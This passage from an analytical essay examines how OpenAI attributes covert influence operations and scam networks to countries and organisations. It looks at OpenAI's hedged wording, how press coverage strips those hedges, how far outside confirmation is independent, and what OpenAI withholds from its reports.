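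OpenAI also mentioned in this passage that it blocks access from North Korea. This is a weak reason for doubt, because it also blocks access from Russia and China and regularly attributes accounts to both. With a separate confidence level, OpenAI might have been able to write that the operators were likely North Korean but that it had low confidence in this judgement, which would have given readers more information than a refusal.

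### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

In its October 2026 report on "Dark Clark", OpenAI had to judge where the operators were, what they controlled and whom they worked for. The operation is named after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank on relations between India and Latin America. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI thought the Russian group likely controlled the centre, because the users' internal reports discussed pay scales and whom to hire and fire. An ordinary employee or an outside observer would be less likely to write about these.

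OpenAI was more cautious about who employed the operators. One candidate was Politology, also known as La Compania, an organisation that grew out of the influence network of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to Johnson, the users asked ChatGPT about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the users also claimed credit for work that others had linked to Politology. That work included a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and graffiti against him in Buenos Aires.

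These claims are not strong evidence, because OpenAI found that some of the operators' reports exaggerated successes or took credit for things that had happened without them. Both people at Politology and outsiders who wanted to impress a boss would report its work as their own. The questions about Politology are also ambiguous, since a competitor might be just as curious about it as an employee.

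The reports had some value. The operators wrote that they had posed as education officials in Lima, told schools to hold events about the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera, and then placed stories about the events in Peruvian and Polish media. Lautman notes that OpenAI confirmed that the articles had appeared. OpenAI still could not determine whether Politology was behind the operation, and leaving this open was reasonable. INPACT investigators had found in July that Politology was paying for ChatGPT, but the invoices related to its work in the Central African Republic and did not link the accounts to Dark Clark.

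OpenAI knew less about who was behind "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian operation in the same report. Its users wrote mainly in Persian and invented seven journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. According to Johnson, OpenAI wrote that the activity resembled "a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign". "Resembled" makes this a judgement about how the operators behaved, and it doesn't identify the company or its client.

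### Different wording in the same report

OpenAI sometimes hedges a claim in one part of a report and states it without a hedge in another. In the introduction to its August 2026 report, OpenAI described the accounts as "originating in Russia", but in the actor section it wrote that they "very likely originated" there. Later it referred to "ChatGPT users in Russia", again without a hedge. In June 2026 OpenAI called both clusters "PRC-origin" under their headings but wrote in the actor sections that they "likely originated in China". It called the July scam network "Cambodia-based" in the introduction, then a few paragraphs later said it was "very likely" from Cambodia.

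The need to keep headings and introductions short may not fully explain the difference. If it did, readers could sensibly ignore them and rely on the actor section. But in the Stop News case, OpenAI expressed more doubt in the summary than in the actor section. It called the operation "likely Russia-origin" in the summary, but wrote in the actor section that the activity "originated in Russia". OpenAI had already investigated the operation in 2024, which may be why the actor section was worded with more certainty. Someone who read only the summary would think there was noticeably more doubt than someone who read the case.

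Some variation is justified, because a statement about several cases can only be as strong as the evidence for the weakest one. In October 2025, OpenAI first described a group of scam networks as having "likely originated" in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and then used "highly likely" for the centre in Myanmar and "very likely" for one of the Nigerian operations.

### What happens to the hedges in the press

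News coverage of the August 2026 report often dropped or weakened the phrase "very likely". Constantinescu (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*, kept it in the text but not in the headline. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, also left it out of the headline and changed it to "likely" in the text. On the American scale, that lowers the probability from 80–95% to 55–80%. The summary of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article reads "OpenAI claims Russian users hid behind VPNs", which attributes the judgement to OpenAI but doesn't indicate how sure OpenAI was.

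The journalists weren't entirely to blame, because OpenAI's own title and introduction had no hedge either. In the June report, however, OpenAI wrote only that the operators likely worked for a Chinese technology company, while the summary of *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* (Viviani, 2026) says that OpenAI "is accusing a Chinese technology company".

The October coverage was more careful in the text than in the headlines. Antoniuk wrote that the operators "appeared to be based in Russia" and that OpenAI had not named a specific threat actor. Johnson noted that OpenAI had not attributed Dark Clark to any Russian agency. But Johnson's headline describes "Iran" and "Russia" as using fake journalists and think tanks, which sounds like a claim about the two governments. Lautman's headline refers to "possible links" to Prigozhin's network and adds that Russia's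 foreign intelligence service, the SVR, now reportedly runs it. The SVR claim comes from a separate Forbidden Stories investigation based on leaked documents. Each claim has its own hedge, but a reader who skims the headline could conclude that OpenAI had caught Russian intelligence.

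## What others confirm and what readers cannot check

Repetition can make an attribution look better supported than it is. ADF Magazine, a publication of the US military's Africa Command, wrote that "Russian operatives" had used an AI platform to create content for Dr Manuel Godsin. The article added no evidence because it was retelling OpenAI's "No Bell" case, and it left out the word "likely". Confirmation has to come from people who know something OpenAI doesn't. They have given OpenAI leads, supplied attributions for it to adopt, reached findings from their own data, and corrected its mistakes.

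### Leads from outside

OpenAI began the No Bell investigation after a lead from Meta. Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026) reports that Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages and described them as a network "originating in Russia". Meta's wording is firmer than OpenAI's "likely", but the two companies' evidence overlaps. The Page settings that OpenAI cited, with administrators in Russia and Ukraine, are Facebook's data, so readers should count them only once. OpenAI's own evidence was the Russian-language instructions from the user's manager, which Meta could not see.

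Leads also carry a risk. Investigators who know that a partner suspects Russia may give too much weight to signs of Russia.

Code for Africa, a network of investigative analysts, later checked the public parts of the case. The University of Oslo told it that no student called Godsin had ever enrolled and that the university had no programme in international crisis management, the subject of his supposed master's degree. Code for Africa confirmed 42 of the 53 articles OpenAI had counted under his name. These had appeared 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight African countries, including Vanguard's. Vanguard took the articles down after Code for Africa contacted it.

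These checks establish that Godsin was invented and that his articles spread widely, but they provide much less evidence about who wrote the articles. Code for Africa noticed that several appeared soon after African Initiative, a Russian news agency in Moscow, had published pieces on the same themes, in one case two days later. But anyone who reads African Initiative could write about the same themes that quickly.

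Microsoft supplied some of the earliest leads. In February 2024, it and OpenAI announced that they had disrupted five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft already tracked all five and was a major investor in OpenAI, so this was a joint finding rather than two separate ones. That August, OpenAI banned accounts from an Iranian operation that Microsoft calls Storm-2035, shortly after Microsoft published information about it.

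When Storm-2035 returned in 2025, OpenAI had its own evidence supporting the link to Iran. The users wrote their prompts in Persian, and Microsoft could not have got those prompts from public posts. They asked for about a dozen tweets at a time, and the X accounts that posted the tweets posed as residents of the US, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. One account that usually wrote in English about Scotland suddenly posted in Spanish, possibly because an operator had mixed up the accounts.

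The most useful lead may have come from researchers who already knew whom they were looking for. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes two invoices from April and May 2026, each for a little over €20. One was for ChatGPT and the other for Claude, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The researchers traced the email addresses on the invoices to Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. OpenAI then connected the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, which it suspended.

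OpenAI would have struggled to work this out from the prompts, because the users had mostly asked for translations and summaries of press reviews, which many journalists and diplomats also need. The customer's name would not have helped either, because one ChatGPT invoice was made out to a French embassy official whom media affiliated with Politology had attacked. The identification therefore depends on the researchers' work with the email addresses, while OpenAI found the related accounts.

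### Attributions that OpenAI adopts

OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) reports the company's own finding that the banned accounts were linked to the two groups' infrastructure, but the claim that the groups are Chinese comes from earlier researchers. For background on the groups, OpenAI pointed to a catalogue that summarises published research, kept by MITRE, an American non-profit.

If the earlier researchers were wrong about China, OpenAI is wrong too. Its report adds no evidence for their view, though it shows that these groups, whoever they are, were probably using ChatGPT. Readers can't check that either, because OpenAI did not publish the infrastructure.

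OpenAI was more explicit about its uncertainty in a case about fraudulent applications for remote IT jobs. It wrote that it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, but said their behaviour was consistent with schemes others had connected to North Korea.

Meta's attribution of Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement matters more, because part of OpenAI's case about "cyber special operations" depends on it. Meta published it in August 2023. Earlier that year, the US Department of Justice had accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass critics abroad. Prosecutors can obtain evidence that a social media company can't, so their accusation may be an independent reason to suspect the police. But Meta could have taken their complaint into account when it made its own attribution.

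### Findings from separate data

Suppose two companies each name the wrong country in one case out of five (an invented figure). If they work separately, both will be right in 16 cases out of 25 and both wrong in one, so when they agree, they are right at least 94% of the time. If the second company accepts the first one's answer, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time.

In May 2024, OpenAI and Meta named the Israeli company STOIC in the same week. OpenAI could see people generating articles and comments for the operation, which it nicknamed "Zero Zeno". Meta could see who ran the accounts on Facebook and Instagram, where some of the text appeared. Each company therefore had strong evidence that the other lacked. However, OpenAI also wrote that its investigations benefited from "industry sharing", and it did not say in its announcement whether it had identified STOIC before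 hearing the name from Meta.

The "A2Z" case is a better example of separate data, though it led to a weaker conclusion. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes comments on X and Facebook that often praised Azerbaijan. OpenAI found about 150 accounts posting them and thought a commercial operator might be responsible, but did not name a company or a country of origin. After OpenAI cut off the operation in early June 2024, the accounts stopped posting. Some started again in late August, and a few of their new posts appeared to be generated by AI models other than OpenAI's.

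In October 2025 OpenAI linked A2Z to an influence operation that Anthropic had described earlier that year. Each company had seen its own users' activity, and a move to another company's model would fit what OpenAI had noticed in August 2024. OpenAI credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the connection but didn't publish the details that matched. The link makes it more likely that one organised group was behind both sets of accounts, though it doesn't identify the group or its clients.

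### How VIGINUM corrected OpenAI

OpenAI's biggest public correction concerned something outsiders could check. *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) reported that websites in the operation seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with several local organisations, including a Welsh school and a Yorkshire church. The supposed partners had announced the arrangements on their own websites. OpenAI took this as a sign that real people were engaging with the operation, and rated it Category Three.

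VIGINUM and other researchers found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add the announcements without the website owners' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) therefore lowered the rating to Category Two. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, but researchers were able to find the mistake because the announcements were on public websites. If OpenAI made a similar mistake with account data, outsiders would have little chance of finding it.

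EEAS's *African initiative* (2025) records that VIGINUM published its findings on the operation on 12 June 2025 with the British Foreign Office and the EU's diplomatic service. VIGINUM said African Initiative appeared to have set up the operation. It also judged that the agency's activities were "likely directed by the Russian state apparatus", according to Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*. OpenAI did not adopt VIGINUM's view of who was behind the operation, and in October again wrote only that the activity was consistent with a marketing company.

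The two views are compatible, because a news agency could hire a marketing company. But VIGINUM's claim is much larger, and it relies partly on other people's work. The Brussels Times' *French agency denounces Russian disinformation initiative in Africa* reports that VIGINUM cited open-source investigators who suspected the news agency's leaders of links to Russian intelligence.

OpenAI started from technical traces in a Meta report, and VIGINUM then drew on what both companies had published. So the three do not independently confirm the operation's Russian origin. OpenAI and VIGINUM come closer to independent confirmation on a smaller point, since VIGINUM saw fewer AI-generated images in the operation's output and OpenAI saw fewer requests for images.

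### What journalists checked in the Burke Institute case

Journalists at *Fortune* and *Le Monde* looked into the International Burke Institute in August 2026. One of them, Quiroz-Gutierrez, spoke to Susan Ariel Aaronson, whom the institute listed as an expert, and searched archived copies of its website. The site existed in February 2025, but he found nothing published on it before October. He also noticed that the institute's list of experts included Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, who had both died before the institute existed.

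The dates don't quite match OpenAI's, since its sample of 36 articles began in September 2025. The institute may have backdated some articles, or the archive may have missed them. *Fortune* overstated one of OpenAI's findings by reporting that 34 of the 36 articles carried the wrong authors' names. OpenAI had written that 34 were copied and gave examples of wrong names.

The institute issued its statement in response to *Le Monde*'s reporting and did not immediately reply to *Fortune*'s own request. *Fortune*'s checks, which don't depend on OpenAI's account data, give readers good reason to distrust the institute. But without that data, the checks can't confirm that the ChatGPT users were in Russia.

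### What OpenAI publishes and what it keeps back

OpenAI usually publishes screenshots, paraphrased prompts, and the names of some websites and social media accounts. It rarely publishes a list of indicators, which are traces such as domains and account names that other investigators can search for.

| Case | What outsiders can search for |
|---|---|
| "Stop News", October 2024 | A list of four website domains |
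| "A2Z", October 2024 | Screenshots, but no list of the roughly 150 accounts |
| Vixen and Keyhole Panda, June 2025 | No infrastructure or account names |
| "Phish and Scripts", October 2025 | Names of hacking groups and malware, but no email addresses |
| "No Bell", February 2026 | Godsin's name, the name of one Facebook Page, and links to some articles |
| "Data Center Bandwagon", June 2026 | Screenshots of X posts and three hashtags |
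| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Names of two Telegram channels and links to the institute's website |

In the hacking cases, OpenAI wrote that it had shared indicators with industry partners. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) similarly states that the company shared intelligence with authorities and partners "where appropriate". Such sharing helps other companies ban the same people, but independent researchers may never see the material.

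Meta has been more open. It put its indicators for Spamouflage in a public spreadsheet on GitHub, which OpenAI linked to in its February 2026 report. OpenAI also began its Stop News investigation with indicators that Meta had published, though it is seldom as open itself. Meta's lists of domains help researchers find more of a network, but they don't show why Meta connected Spamouflage with the police.

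OpenAI usually withholds connection data, full prompts and details of how it detects abuse. It often also omits the number of accounts and the dates of the bans, and sometimes the name of a company it suspects. In May 2024 it said that it publishes its findings to promote information sharing and good practice, but it does not similarly explain in the reports why it leaves information out.

Privacy is a strong reason to withhold full prompts. Scammers in Cambodia gave ChatGPT reports on individual victims, and the Chinese law enforcement user wrote about operations against named dissidents. Publishing such prompts in full could hurt the targets again. OpenAI has redacted details from scammers' documents and blurred comments by unrelated people in its screenshots. Also, if OpenAI is wrong about a user, publishing connection data would expose an innocent person.

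Operators also learn from what investigators publish. VIGINUM found that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI reported on it. Several operations have removed long dashes from their text, apparently because people online began to treat them as a sign of AI.

Neither argument justifies all the omissions. Publishing the number of banned accounts or the month of a ban would rarely endanger a victim or help an operator, who presumably knows how many accounts stopped working and when. OpenAI could also say which kinds of evidence supported an attribution, such as payment details or a shared device, without publishing the data. If even that would reveal too much, OpenAI could let an outside researcher examine the evidence in confidence.

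### When OpenAI has a stake in the case

OpenAI both investigates the accounts and decides which cases to publish. It usually has little obvious stake in which country a network comes from, but it had a clearer one in the June 2026 report. One operation in that report, "Data Center Bandwagon", blamed data centres, which OpenAI needs, for high electricity bills. Accounts connected with the other, "Tech and Tariffs", claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

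The timing made this more politically sensitive. E&E News' *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* called data centres a flashpoint ahead of the midterm elections and expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the findings echoed recent rhetoric from others in the tech industry. Supporters of data centres could dismiss Americans who object for ordinary reasons as tools of China.

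OpenAI did a good deal to prevent that reading. It called the debate legitimate and wrote that the operators had exploited existing concerns. It reported no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity and put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. A company determined to blame China for public opposition would probably have claimed a larger effect. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* says in its headline that the operation "achieved basically nothing", which is close to OpenAI's assessment but blunter.

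Others stated OpenAI's claims more strongly than OpenAI had. Bloomberg's headline described the accounts as fuelling the opposition, although OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts it identified. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from a Washington think tank, cites OpenAI for the claim that the operators worked "on behalf of Beijing". OpenAI had written that one group likely worked for a private company with provincial clients, and that it could not establish the other group's affiliation. The paper's title also refers to more than one technology company, but OpenAI described only one.

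OpenAI's own interest shows more in the importance it gave the campaigns. It gave these two a report of their own, although it had covered earlier operations with similarly small audiences alongside other cases. OpenAI described AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership" and warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". It also found the timing of the posts about ChatGPT notable, because they followed a Chinese Communist Party meeting that had made AI a priority. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, since posts about AI at almost any time in late 2025 would have been close to some important event in the US-China technology dispute.

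The comparison with rare earths is stronger. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant had found that Spamouflage attacked the mining company Lynas in 2022 over a planned plant in Texas, and later attacked two other rare earth companies. Neither organisation was defending its own reputation. Their work makes it more plausible that a Chinese operation would attack an American AI company, though it doesn't show that this one did.

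OpenAI called the claims about leaked ChatGPT data "entirely false" but cited no outside investigation. It was the accused party and the only one with full access to the relevant systems. Its evidence that the accounts making these claims belonged to the "Tech and Tariffs" network came from public posts on X, which outsiders could in principle have examined. X appears to have suspended the accounts that quoted the same tweet, and to have done so without relying on OpenAI's assessment. The suspensions support the view that the accounts were fake, but not that they were Chinese. Because the accounts are suspended, researchers who want to check their connection to the network have to rely largely on OpenAI's screenshots.
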